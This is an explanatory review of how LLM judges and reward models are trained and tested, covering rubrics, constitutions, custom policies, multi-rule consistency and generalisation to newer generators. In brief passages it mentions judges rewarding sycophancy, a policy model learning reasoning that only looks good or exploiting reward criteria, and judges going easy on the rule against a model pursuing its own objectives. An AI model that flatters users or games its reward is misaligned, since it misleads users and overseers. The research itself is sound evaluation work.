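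Zhang and colleagues measured how often this kind of problem occurs. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of responses, chosen to be difficult. In many of them, the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes/no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses. The researchers then tested the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written from the prompt, and with the human one:

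| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The judges were much better at applying a good rubric than at writing one. In one case, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB queries in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human-written rubric required the response to admit this and define which queries it supported. The model's rubric instead required particular libraries and complete coverage, so the judge rejected an honest partial solution in favour of one that falsely claimed to handle everything. In another case, a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred a response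 that invented a rate of 3% to one that asked for the rate.

The gap was largest on safety pairs. Gemini 3 Flash scored 25.3% on them with its own rubrics, far below guessing, and 91.3% with the human rubrics, which stated when a response should be a refusal.

Longer rubrics didn't solve the problem. Five prompting methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and most of the criteria they produced matched nothing in the human rubric, though some of those may still have been reasonable. Sampling more rubrics hardly helped either. However, the benchmark didn't include a generator trained on contrasts. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) is a later attempt to close the gap.

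Even with the human rubrics, the judges got about 15% of the pairs wrong. One rubric for a programming question required a complete replacement for a function. The judge noted that response B didn't provide one, then chose B anyway for its better explanation. The judge failed to apply the rubric, and marking some criteria as essential might prevent this.

Human-written rubrics aren't always the best. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), people preferred an automated method's rubrics for research questions to human-written ones, which won 28% of the time.

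### What human-written rubrics cost

Writing rubrics by hand takes a lot of work. For RubricBench, two annotators wrote each rubric independently, a senior reviewer merged the two versions, and a final check removed contradictions and overlaps. Zhang and colleagues say this process limited the size of the benchmark, but they don't report how much it cost.

If each annotator needed 20 minutes and the reviewer 10, a rubric would cost roughly $23 at the $28 an hour that Chang and colleagues paid for how-to annotations. The 3,000 rubrics used to train CDRRM's generator would then cost about $70,000, and specialists would charge more. GPT-5's verdicts in the same project cost a fraction of a cent each. Generated rubrics are longer and can need several calls, so they should cost cents each.

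A developer may not need a complete human rubric. RubricBench reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% when given only two randomly chosen human criteria per prompt, compared with 58.0% when it used a full rubric of its own. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit for less money by paying people to write only the two or three criteria most likely to decide the verdict and leaving the rest to a model.

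## Training judges on a constitution or a set of rules

A constitution applies to every prompt, so nobody has to write new criteria for each one. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior, fixed before the judge reads the request, and a rubric as that prior updated on the request. One written rule can also replace thousands of individual labels. If a judge can recognise medical advice from the words "don't give medical advice", nobody has to label examples of it.

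### How rules replaced labels, 2022 to 2024

In September 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind presented a chatbot called Sparrow in *Improving Alignment of Dialogue Agents via Targeted Human Judgements*. They wrote 23 rules for it, such as not pretending to be human. A rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and labelled whether it had. The rules made the labelling more focused, but people still supplied every label. The researchers used these labels to train a rule model to estimate the probability that a response broke a given rule. Its input included the text of the rule, so one model could cover all 23. They combined its output with an ordinary preference model's score to reward the chatbot. People who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

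Three months later, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's verdicts. *Constitutional AI* begins with a supervised stage, in which a model answers harmful requests, criticises its answers under a principle, rewrites them and trains on the rewrites. The judge comes from the next stage:

1. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to a harmful request.
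2. A feedback model reads the request, both responses and one of 16 principles, chosen at random. A principle might ask which response a wise and ethical person would be more likely to give.
3. The researchers take the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. If it gives "A" 60% and "B" 20%, the label is 75% for A and 25% for B.
4. They train a scalar reward model, which they call a preference model, on these labels together with human comparisons of helpfulness.
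5. The preference model supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

Like split human votes, these labels let the preference model learn how clear each preference was. When the feedback model reasoned before its verdict, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. They also report that sampling from many principles made the preference model more robust than using a single one.

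The training set had about 183,000 comparisons labelled by the model and 135,000 labelled by people. Unlike Sparrow's rule model, the preference model does not take a principle as input. It learns a blend of all 16, so changing one means relabelling the comparisons and retraining the model.

OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) kept the rules separate for longer. A prompted model estimates the probability that each of several simple statements about a response is true, such as "it contains an apology" or "it is judgmental". The reward is:

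R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

R_helpful is the score from a reward model for helpfulness, φᵢ is the probability that statement i is true of the response, and wᵢ is the statement's weight. If a response has a 0.9 probability of containing an apology, with a weight of 1, and a 0.2 probability of containing judgmental language, with a weight of −2, the rules add 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The researchers fitted the weights so that ideal responses outscored worse ones in a set of synthetic examples. The resulting policy model scored 97.1 on a measure that balances safety against needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback.

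*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, gave the judge the relevant part of the written safety specification. The judge used it to select examples for SFT and then to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy model learned to recall the specification and reason about it without human-written answers. The judge didn't receive this reasoning during reinforcement learning, because rewarding it directly might have taught the policy model to write reasoning that merely looked good.

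### Claude's constitution as an adjustable reward

A judge with a long specification still has to decide how much each part counts. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, made these weights visible. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 into 329 criteria, then revised the list repeatedly. Each criterion had to measure a single behaviour, with a higher score meaning more of it, so overly harsh and overly soft feedback have separate criteria.

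For some criteria, the judge compares the policy model's response with new responses to an altered prompt. A single favourable review of a poem, for example, doesn't show whether the praise reflects the poem's quality or is flattery. The judge can compare it with reviews generated after removing the user's remark that they love the poem, and score how much the substance changed.

The experiments used 89 of the 329 criteria, mostly those on which the sampled responses differed. Three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate responses on the criteria and separately ranked the same responses under the constitution. The researchers then fitted a linear model to find the weights that best predicted the rankings from the scores.

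The weights showed that Gemma's reward favoured flattery, which the constitution explicitly discourages. Its fitted weight for sycophancy was positive, while Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Suppose useful criticism has a weight of 1 and sycophancy a weight of 0.3. An honest review that scores 0.7 for criticism and 0 for sycophancy gets a reward of 0.7, while a flattering review that scores 0.5 for criticism and 1 for sycophancy gets 0.8. If the sycophancy weight is −0.3 instead, the honest review still gets 0.7, but the flattering one gets 0.2. The same fault in Constitutional AI's preference model would have been hidden among its parameters.

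To test such changes, Gaebler and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. With a stronger penalty on sycophancy, a model's ratings of a text depended less on whether the user liked or disliked it. This effect extended to arguments, although the training texts were poems and mathematical solutions. Giving more weight to fulfilling requests made the models both more helpful and more harmful, so developers can use the weights to choose a balance between the two but not to remove the trade-off.

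The criteria can also limit how much bias the reward learns from biased labels. The researchers altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the policy model. The criteria-based reward passed on little, because its discrimination criterion measures unequal treatment but not which gender benefits.

The method still depends on accurate scores, and developers can't directly control anything the criteria omit. Choosing among fixed candidates also optimizes the reward less strongly than reinforcement learning would, so these results don't show whether a policy model could learn to exploit the criteria.

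### Policies that users supply

A company may need rules that no general constitution contains. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds its chatbot had wrongly offered, and a judge trained to detect violence and hate speech wouldn't have flagged those offers. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) trained judges to read a policy supplied by the user and decide whether a conversation complies with it.

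The researchers hand-wrote about 500 rules, such as "Do not give discounts", and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined these into 40,000 policies, typically with three or four rules each, and had models write a conversation for every policy. GPT-4o then checked each conversation against one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. A conversation that broke any rule got the label "fail". DynaGuard has to give the same label after reading the whole policy at once.

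Training consisted of SFT on 40,000 of these examples and 40,000 from older safety datasets, followed by GRPO on 11,000. A third of the SFT examples included reasoning. Tests on a 4-billion-parameter model show what each ingredient contributed. The scores are F1, which balances missed violations against false alarms. WildGuard tests ordinary safety, and DynaBench contains 543 conversations with policies whose rules don't appear in the training data:

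| Training of Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Safety data, SFT and GRPO | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Policy data, SFT on labels only | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| Policy data, SFT with reasoning, then GRPO | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both kinds of data (80,000 examples), SFT and GRPO | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Safety training barely helped judges apply custom policies. Reasoning and reinforcement learning did not improve results on DynaBench, where supervised fine-tuning on the labels was enough. They did add almost 15 points on WildGuard, which was out of distribution for a judge trained only on policy data.

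A later retest suggests that DynaGuard's ability to apply new policies has limits. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, built a test from records of AI agents using tools, with policies of 1 to 100 rules, and trained their own judge on similar data:

| Judge | Accuracy on DynaBench | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% |
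| GPT-5.2, prompted | 83.1% | 76.1% |

Each trained judge beat the other on its own kind of material, and the prompted model beat both on DynaBench. Half the cases in AdaGuard's test are violations, so DynaGuard's 64.1% is only 14 points better than guessing.

In some of the examples in AdaGuard's dataset, the policy changes while the agent's actions stay the same. The rubric studies had no examples of this kind. Other examples keep the policy and change the actions.

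AdaGuard also has to name the violated rules, and its reward in reinforcement learning gives partial credit. If an agent broke rules 2 and 5, naming both scores 1, naming only rule 2 scores 0.33, and finding no violation scores −0.5. A reward based only on whether the judge detects a violation would give full marks for naming only rule 2. The verdict's tokens always carry two thirds of the training weight, so that long explanations don't dilute the verdict. The 8-billion-parameter judge named exactly the right rules in 77.1% of cases. Accuracy was already 88.4% before reinforcement learning, so most of the judge's ability came from SFT.

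### One rule at a time or all at once

DynaGuard's labels assume that single-rule verdicts add up: a conversation breaks the policy if it breaks any rule in it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested whether judges' own verdicts add up in this way. They reduced OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, to 57 short rules, such as "Be warm" and "Do not encourage self-harm". Six judges assessed 500 exchanges between users and chatbots, answering "yes" (a violation), "no" or "unsure". The researchers collected three kinds of verdict:

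- The whole-ruleset verdict states whether the response breaks any of the 57 rules.
- Same-call verdicts cover each rule separately, but the judge writes them all in the same output as the whole-ruleset verdict.
- Separate-call verdicts come from 57 independent calls, each with only one rule.

With "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0, a judge is inconsistent on a response if:

whole-ruleset verdict ≠ highest separate-call verdict

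In one case, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The chatbot called melatonin generally safe, gave a dose and said it would probably try it. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it read only the rule against regulated advice, such as medical advice, but not when it read all 57 rules.

Inconsistency rose with the number of rules, from roughly 10–30% of responses with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Requiring the judge to write down a verdict on every rule before the final one helped some judges and hurt others:

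| Judge | Final verdict only | Verdict on every rule first |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.8% | 47.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 40.0% |

The judges were nearly always more lenient when they read a rule alongside the others than when they read it alone. Many of the largest shifts were in rules of style, such as "Be concise and conversational", where leniency may be sensible. A long answer breaks that rule taken alone, but the full list also calls for thoroughness and a length that suits the user. The judges were also more lenient on more serious rules, including the one that forbids a model to pursue its own objectives.

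The real Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. Adding these ranks lowered inconsistency for three judges, raised it for two and made no clear difference for one. Every judge was still inconsistent on more than 20% of responses under a looser measure that ignores missed violations of any rule below the top rank.

### Does the measure exaggerate the problem?

Inconsistency would grow with the number of rules even if the rules had no influence on each other. Suppose a judge raises a false alarm in 1% of single-rule calls, independently for each rule, and its whole-ruleset verdicts are always correct. With two rules, its separate verdicts would flag 2% of the responses that break no rule. With 57 rules, they would flag:

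1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44%

The judge's inconsistency on clean responses would therefore climb from 2% to 44%, a rise much like the one in the experiment.

The same-call verdicts partly answer this objection. They agreed almost perfectly with the whole-ruleset verdicts, so the judges can combine 57 verdicts correctly when they have them in one place. The disagreement must come from the judges reaching different verdicts on individual rules in the separate calls, and those calls may still be producing false alarms.

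Liao and colleagues also compared each rule's violation rate in the two settings. Because they compared one rule at a time, false alarms on the other 56 can't inflate the result. The rate changed by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge. This is good evidence that context changes how judges apply a rule, but it doesn't show which verdict is right, because a judge that raised more false alarms when it read a rule alone would produce the same pattern.

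Repeated runs rule out chance as the main explanation. If the false alarms in the example were random, two runs of the 57 calls would give different combined verdicts on 49% of clean responses, and taking the median of five runs for each rule would cut the share of clean responses flagged from 44% to less than 0.1%. In the experiment, repeated runs mostly agreed regardless of the number of rules, and using medians hardly changed the inconsistency rate. The judges' inconsistencies were stable, so any false alarms must recur from run to run.

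Judging one rule at a time gives a better verdict in some cases and a worse one in others. In one case, a chatbot told a passenger who had been drinking to take over driving from her drunker husband. GPT-OSS-120B called this a violation when given only the rule on encouraging illegal behaviour, but called the advice safe when given the full list. The single-rule verdict is clearly better. In another case, a user who felt unreal asked for proof of being alive, and the chatbot's suggestions included gently touching the back of the throat to trigger the gag reflex. Given only the rule about preventing imminent harm, Gemma's reasoning went back and forth at length before it called this a violation. That looks more like a false alarm, and the full-list verdict of no violation seems reasonable.

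Judges that read a whole policy can also be too strict. On AdaGuard's test, which has reference labels, GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the violations but flagged about 42% of the compliant cases.

### Training a judge to be consistent

Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-31B to bring its whole-ruleset verdicts into line with its separate ones. They first tried SFT, but consistent judgments were expensive to collect and the results generalised poorly. GRPO worked better. Before training, the original model judged each rule twice in separate calls. For rule i, let aᵢ be the share of those two verdicts that aren't "yes", and bᵢ the share that are "no". With Π standing for the product over all the rules, the reward for a whole-ruleset verdict is:

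- "yes": 1 − Πaᵢ
- "unsure": Πaᵢ − Πbᵢ
- "no": Πbᵢ

The reward for each answer is the estimated probability that the original model's separate verdicts would combine to give that answer. Suppose two rules each got one "yes" and one "no", and the other 55 got "no" twice. Then Πaᵢ and Πbᵢ are both 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the reward is 0.75 for "yes", 0.25 for "no" and 0 for "unsure".

Smaller rewards encouraged the judge to list a verdict for every rule and to make its final verdict match the list. A penalty kept its answers to single-rule prompts close to the original model's.

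On held-out responses, inconsistency fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Training changed 36.4% of the full-ruleset verdicts and only 3.7% of the single-rule ones, so the judge mostly moved in the intended direction. Its reasoning on the full ruleset grew from an average of 1,600 tokens to 2,200, and it examined individual rules in more depth.

The reward treats the original model's separate verdicts as the standard, including any false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per rule, "yes" earns an average reward of 0.44 on a response that breaks no rule. Above a rate of about 1.2%, "yes" earns more than "no", and training pushes the judge to flag such responses. Something like this may have happened to a second judge, Qwen3-8B. Its inconsistency also fell substantially, but it ended up answering "yes" to the full ruleset almost every time. Gemma kept using all three answers.

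### Rewriting the rules

The researchers also reduced inconsistency without changing the judge, by rewriting the ruleset with a method called RuleForge. One model looks for responses on which the rules are ambiguous, and another amends the rules to settle those cases. RuleForge measures ambiguity as the entropy, or spread, of a panel's verdicts. The researchers formed the panel by prompting Gemma to read the rules in twelve different ways. A penalty discourages amendments that depart from a rule's original intent.

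"Be warm", for example, became an instruction to use a friendly and empathetic tone unless the user's prompt or a requested persona calls for something else. A judge given only this rule can now apply the exception. The rewritten rulesets also contain meta-rules that set what takes priority in a conflict, and every single-rule call to the judge includes them.

The researchers tested the two rulesets with the highest training reward across ten runs. These made Gemma consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out responses where it had been inconsistent, while 4.0% went from consistent to inconsistent.

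The two rulesets settle conflicts differently, however. One puts the safety and legal rules above everything else, while the other puts the user's explicit instructions above them, a priority few developers would want. Both got a perfect score for preserving the original intent, and Liao and colleagues considered both valid readings of the simplified list, which didn't rank its rules. They stress that the hierarchy is up to the ruleset's designers. A judge can apply either version consistently, so the inconsistency rate can't show which one a developer should use.

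### Where human labels still enter

Consistency can't replace accuracy, since a judge that answers "no" to everything is perfectly consistent and never detects a violation. Liao and colleagues had no gold labels, and they point out that the Model Spec has no agreed ground truth. Their results therefore show that training made Gemma's verdicts more consistent, but not that it made them better.

Human judgment is also part of the other methods, though often less visibly. Constitutional AI kept human labels for helpfulness. Hoover and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's labels on samples of 40 conversations, and improved the process over four rounds until agreement reached 90%. People then checked 743 of the finished training examples, chosen to be harder than average, and agreed with the label on 92.6%. This supports labelling rule by rule, at least for specific rules. The researchers had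 removed ambiguous rules, and "Only authorize returns for orders placed in the last 60 days" leaves less room for interpretation than "Be warm".

Labels can also help to write the rules. *MAC* (Thareja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled documents to learn rules for marking private information. One model applies the current rules, and others study its errors and propose adding, editing or removing a rule. The method keeps a change only if it improves the score on the current batch. Rules learned from 160 labelled court documents scored 67.3 on F1, compared with 57.3 for the best standard tool, though the test had only 16 documents. One learned rule marks specific dates of births and deaths but leaves vague references such as "on a day in June" unmarked. People can read and correct such a rule, which they can't do with a judge's weights.

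When a judge applies a long constitution, people can usefully label the cases where checking one rule at a time and checking all the rules together give different verdicts. These labels would show whether the judge is too strict when it checks rules separately or too lenient when it checks them together, and for which rules. People would also need to label a random sample of the remaining cases, because the verdicts don't differ when the judge misses a violation both ways.

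## Testing a judge on new models and new questions

Developers often test a judge on a random part of its own dataset, so the test pairs contain responses from the same generators as the training pairs, and often the same questions. If a dataset has five pairs for each question and the developer holds back 10% of the pairs at random, almost every test pair will share its question with a pair in the training set. In use, however, the judge will receive new questions and responses from newer models.

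Singh and colleagues built one of their judges from Mistral-24B and trained it on responses from weaker, mostly older models. Its consistent accuracy was 76.9% on new responses to its training questions, 71.4% on new questions, and 65.2% when stronger models had answered those new questions. A random split would have given a result close to 76.9%.

### Five separate tests

| Test | Questions | Generators |
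|---|---|---|
| New responses | Seen in training | Same as in training |
| New questions | Unseen | Same as in training |
| Newer generators | Unseen | Newer, usually stronger |
| Older generators | Unseen | Older, usually weaker |
| New kinds of task | Unseen, in another subject, format or language | Any |

FLAMe's held-out tasks belong in the last row, as do rubrics that set a new standard.

A judge can work well on new models but fail on new questions. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a model that scores the work of AI agents and measures how likely it is to rank a successful run above a failed one. Adding a second agent model's runs to the training data raised this probability from 0.795 to 0.835 on an agent model that wasn't in the data, close to the 0.86 for those that were. On benchmarks that weren't in the training data, the judge did no better than an untrained version, whatever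 the size of the training pool.

### How the experiment worked

Singh and colleagues used two sets of questions with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Nine models answered each question 20 times, and the researchers calculated each model's pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct. On DeepScaleR, the four models they called weak scored between 0.17 and 0.26, and the five they called strong scored between 0.42 and 0.50.

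The weak group stands for the models that exist when a developer trains a judge, and the strong group for those that come later. But Ministral-8B, which is in the weak group, came out a month after two of the strong models, so the experiment is about strength rather than age.

Training and testing took four steps:

1. The researchers paired a correct response with an incorrect one from the same generator. Each judge trained on responses from either three weak generators or three strong ones, never including its own base model.
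2. GPT-4o wrote several judgments of each pair. The researchers kept only pairs with at least one correct and one incorrect judgment, so that SFT and DPO could use the same pairs.
3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B with SFT, with DPO, and with the two losses combined. Each DeepScaleR training set had 70,000 examples.
4. They tested every judge on 2,500 pairs per test set, in both orders. The weak and strong test sets had the same questions.

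### The measures

All the measures are differences in consistent accuracy. Write A(weak → strong) for the accuracy of a judge trained on weak responses and tested on strong ones, with questions it hasn't seen:

- Future-proofing = A(weak → strong) − A(weak → weak)
- Refresh advantage = A(strong → strong) − A(weak → strong)
- Backward compatibility = A(strong → weak) − A(weak → weak)
- Compatibility shift = A(strong → weak) − A(strong → strong)
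- Question generalisation = accuracy on unseen questions − accuracy on seen questions, with the same generators in training and testing

These are the raw DeepScaleR scores for Ministral-8B with SFT and DPO combined:

| Training responses | Tested on weak responses | Tested on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | 33.81% | 29.14% |
| Weak | 56.72% | 53.26% |
| Strong | 58.82% | 60.86% |

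The judge trained on weak responses scored 56.72% on weak models' responses and 53.26% on stronger models' responses, so its future-proofing is −3.5 points. The judge trained on strong responses scored 60.86% on strong responses, a refresh advantage of 7.6 points over the first judge. It scored 58.82% on weak responses, which also beat the first judge and gives a backward compatibility of +2.1 points. Its compatibility shift, from strong responses to weak ones, is −2.0 points. It scored 67.30% on questions it had seen in training, so its question generalisation is 60.86 − 67.30 = −6.4 points.

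### Newer and older generators

On DeepScaleR, every judge trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, and every judge gained from retraining on strong responses:

| Base model | Training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | 0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | −5.5 | 7.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | −3.2 | 4.0 | −0.9 |
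| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | −1.6 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Both | −3.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | −3.2 | 4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | −6.2 | 5.9 | −2.9 |

Retraining added at least 4 points with DPO or the combined loss, but no more than 2 with SFT. In the raw scores, the 7.6-point gain belongs to Ministral-8B with the combined loss. The paper's text attributes it to Mistral-24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more, which the raw scores don't support. On weak responses, three of the retrained judges improved and none lost more than 3.3 points, so a developer could usually replace the old judge rather than keep it to evaluate older models.

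With 2,500 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a single small difference is weak evidence. Agreement across judges is better evidence, although their results aren't independent because the judges share test pairs.

### Are strong models' mistakes just harder to spot?

A judge could do worse on strong responses because they differ from its training data or because anyone would find them harder to judge. The untrained models help to separate these explanations. They also did worse on strong responses, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Averaging the raw scores over all nine combinations of base model and training method gives these gains over the untrained models:

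| Training responses | Gain on weak responses | Gain on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 19.4 points | 19.3 points |
| Strong | 18.3 points | 23.3 points |

Training on weak responses helped just as much on strong responses as on weak ones. The negative future-proofing scores therefore seem to come mostly from harder test pairs, not from a failure to generalise. (The comparison is rough because some untrained scores were close to the 25% expected from coin tosses.)

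But difficulty can't explain everything. If strong responses were simply harder to judge, judges trained on them should still have done better on weak responses, but eight of the nine did worse on weak responses than on strong ones. Judges trained on strong responses also scored 4 points higher on strong responses than judges trained on weak responses did. The judges apparently learn something specific to the responses they train on, which is a good reason to retrain them.

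*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that strong models' mistakes are harder to detect. The researchers prompted models that had not been trained as judges to decide whether a single solution was correct. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Weaker models more often contradicted themselves or made other surface errors. A stronger model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves fewer clues.

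On MMLU-Pro, Singh and colleagues trained judges from only the two Mistral-family models, with 10,000 examples each. The effects were in the same direction but smaller. All six judges trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Retraining added 1.3 to 4.4 points, again with the smallest gains from SFT. The effects may be smaller because judging answers to knowledge questions depends less on following a long argument, or because the training set was smaller.

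### New questions

On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 trained judges did worse on new questions than on new responses to questions from their training data. The largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B trained on strong responses with the combined loss. The untrained models' scores changed by less than 2 points between the same test sets, so the new questions weren't much harder. The trained judges had probably memorised some of the answers. If the response ending in 408 often won in a judge's training data, the judge can recognise a correct answer to that question without checking the working.

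SFT produced the smallest drop in five of the six comparisons, but that doesn't make it the best method. Mistral-24B trained with SFT on strong responses scored 50.1% on seen questions and 47.7% on unseen ones. Trained with the combined loss, it scored 81.3% and 71.1%, which is a larger drop but still 23 points better on unseen questions.

On MMLU-Pro, all 12 judges did worse on unseen questions, by 1.1 to 4.5 points, and the SFT judges had the smallest drop each time. Singh and colleagues suggest training on the questions that the judge is likely to meet. This makes sense for a judge that will always work with one fixed set of questions, as long as the developer doesn't expect the same accuracy on other questions.

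### Continual training

Instead of starting again, a developer can continue training an existing judge on newer responses. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained on weak responses for three epochs and gave them one more epoch on strong responses. This took about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for training a new judge. The table shows consistent accuracy on unseen DeepScaleR questions:

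| Base model | Test responses | Weak-trained judge | Continued on strong | New judge trained on strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | Strong | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Strong | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Weak | 39.4% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
| Ministral-8B | Weak | 56.4% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| Mistral-24B | Weak | 68.6% | 66.8% | 66.3% |

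The paper concludes that continual training adapts judges in a more balanced way and largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch on strong responses. The scores don't support the second claim, because judges retrained from scratch were still 3.7 to 4.3 points better on strong responses. Balance can also be misleading, as with Ministral-8B, whose gap between weak and strong responses narrowed because it got worse on the weak ones.

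These runs used β = 1.0 in the DPO loss, which keeps the judge close to its starting point. With β = 0.1, Llama improved more on strong responses (to 38.4%), but the other two judges did worse on both test sets than they had before the extra training. More steps or a mixture of old and new responses might work better, but Singh and colleagues tested neither.

### How far the results extend

Every pair in these experiments has one objectively correct answer, so the results give little evidence of how well the judges would choose between two correct explanations or two stories. For each generator, the researchers also dropped any question it got right or wrong all 20 times, which removed many of the easiest and hardest problems. The judges had 8 to 24 billion parameters. The strong generators date from 2024 and early 2025, so today's models may make different kinds of mistakes.

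The experiments also left out reinforcement learning. Later studies compared it with SFT on unfamiliar tasks, though not across older and newer generators. Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained judges at Meta to answer yes/no questions about single images, such as whether an image is unsafe. They then asked the judges to choose between two images:

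| Judge | Safety, single image (familiar) | Safety, two images (new) | Match with text, two images (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 72.8 | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| SFT | 89.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 82.2 | 60.6 |

The scores are F1, averaged over the two possible answers. The SFT judge was the best on the familiar safety test and by far the worst on the new one, so a developer relying on an ordinary held-out set would have chosen the wrong judge. Reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap on the new test, because the judge trained with it also reasoned before its verdict, while the SFT judge was trained on labels.

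Other results are less favourable. *RoboJudge* (2026) tested judges of robot videos on two outside benchmarks. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT raised the correlation with physics labels from 0.299 to 0.346 on one benchmark but lowered the score from 0.105 to 0.093 on the other. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a judge trained by reinforcement learning on several domains scored 58.1% on ordinary chat, which was not one of them, below the 59.4% its base model scored without that training.

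### Other languages

Testing a judge in a new language is useful because the task can stay the same. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) translated Prometheus's training data into Spanish and Basque and fine-tuned judges with SFT. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter judges' scores on Basque correlated with the gold scores at 0.57 on average. Training in English raised this to 0.64, so part of what the judges learned carried over to Basque. The correlation was 0.72 after training in Basque and 0.77 after training in all three languages.

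Those test responses came from the same kind of process as the training data. On FLASK, where people assigned the reference scores, fine-tuning raised an 8-billion-parameter judge's result in English from 0.30 to 0.39 but lowered a 70-billion-parameter judge's from 0.59 to 0.44. (Another table in the paper gives 0.52 for the larger judge before training, which would make the drop smaller.) On the test that resembled its training data, the larger judge had improved from 0.80 to 0.90. With each epoch of training, it gave more responses the top score of 5.

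Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, trained judges to assess how native a response sounds in 47 language varieties. Reinforcement learning on all of them raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on preferences from 57.1% to 60.0%, while SFT on scores alone lowered it to 53.7%. Reinforcement learning on English data alone made the judge worse across the languages than it was with no training. The task may explain why this differs from the Basque results, since knowing what sounds native in English is little help in judging what sounds native in Thai.

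### A test protocol

1. Split the data by question before making any pairs, and keep all translations of one prompt template on the same side of the split, a precaution that the MENLO researchers took.
2. Build the five test sets from the first table, changing one thing at a time. For the generator tests, have old and new models answer the same unseen questions.
3. Run the judge's untrained base model and a strong prompted model on every set. If the base model's score also falls on a new generator's responses, the pairs are probably harder.
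4. Include close calls. de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, made medical responses with varying numbers of errors. Their best judge chose correctly on 90% of the pairs with the widest gaps in quality and 69% of those with the narrowest.
5. Record unreadable verdicts separately from wrong ones, and judge some pairs several times. De Oliveira and colleagues ran each pair three times and compared how often the judge was right at least once with how often it was right every time.
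6. Before replacing a judge, run the old and new versions on the same pairs. If the new judge corrects 60 of 500 verdicts and gets 40 wrong that used to be right, its accuracy rises by 4 points, but the 40 new mistakes may all concern one subject.

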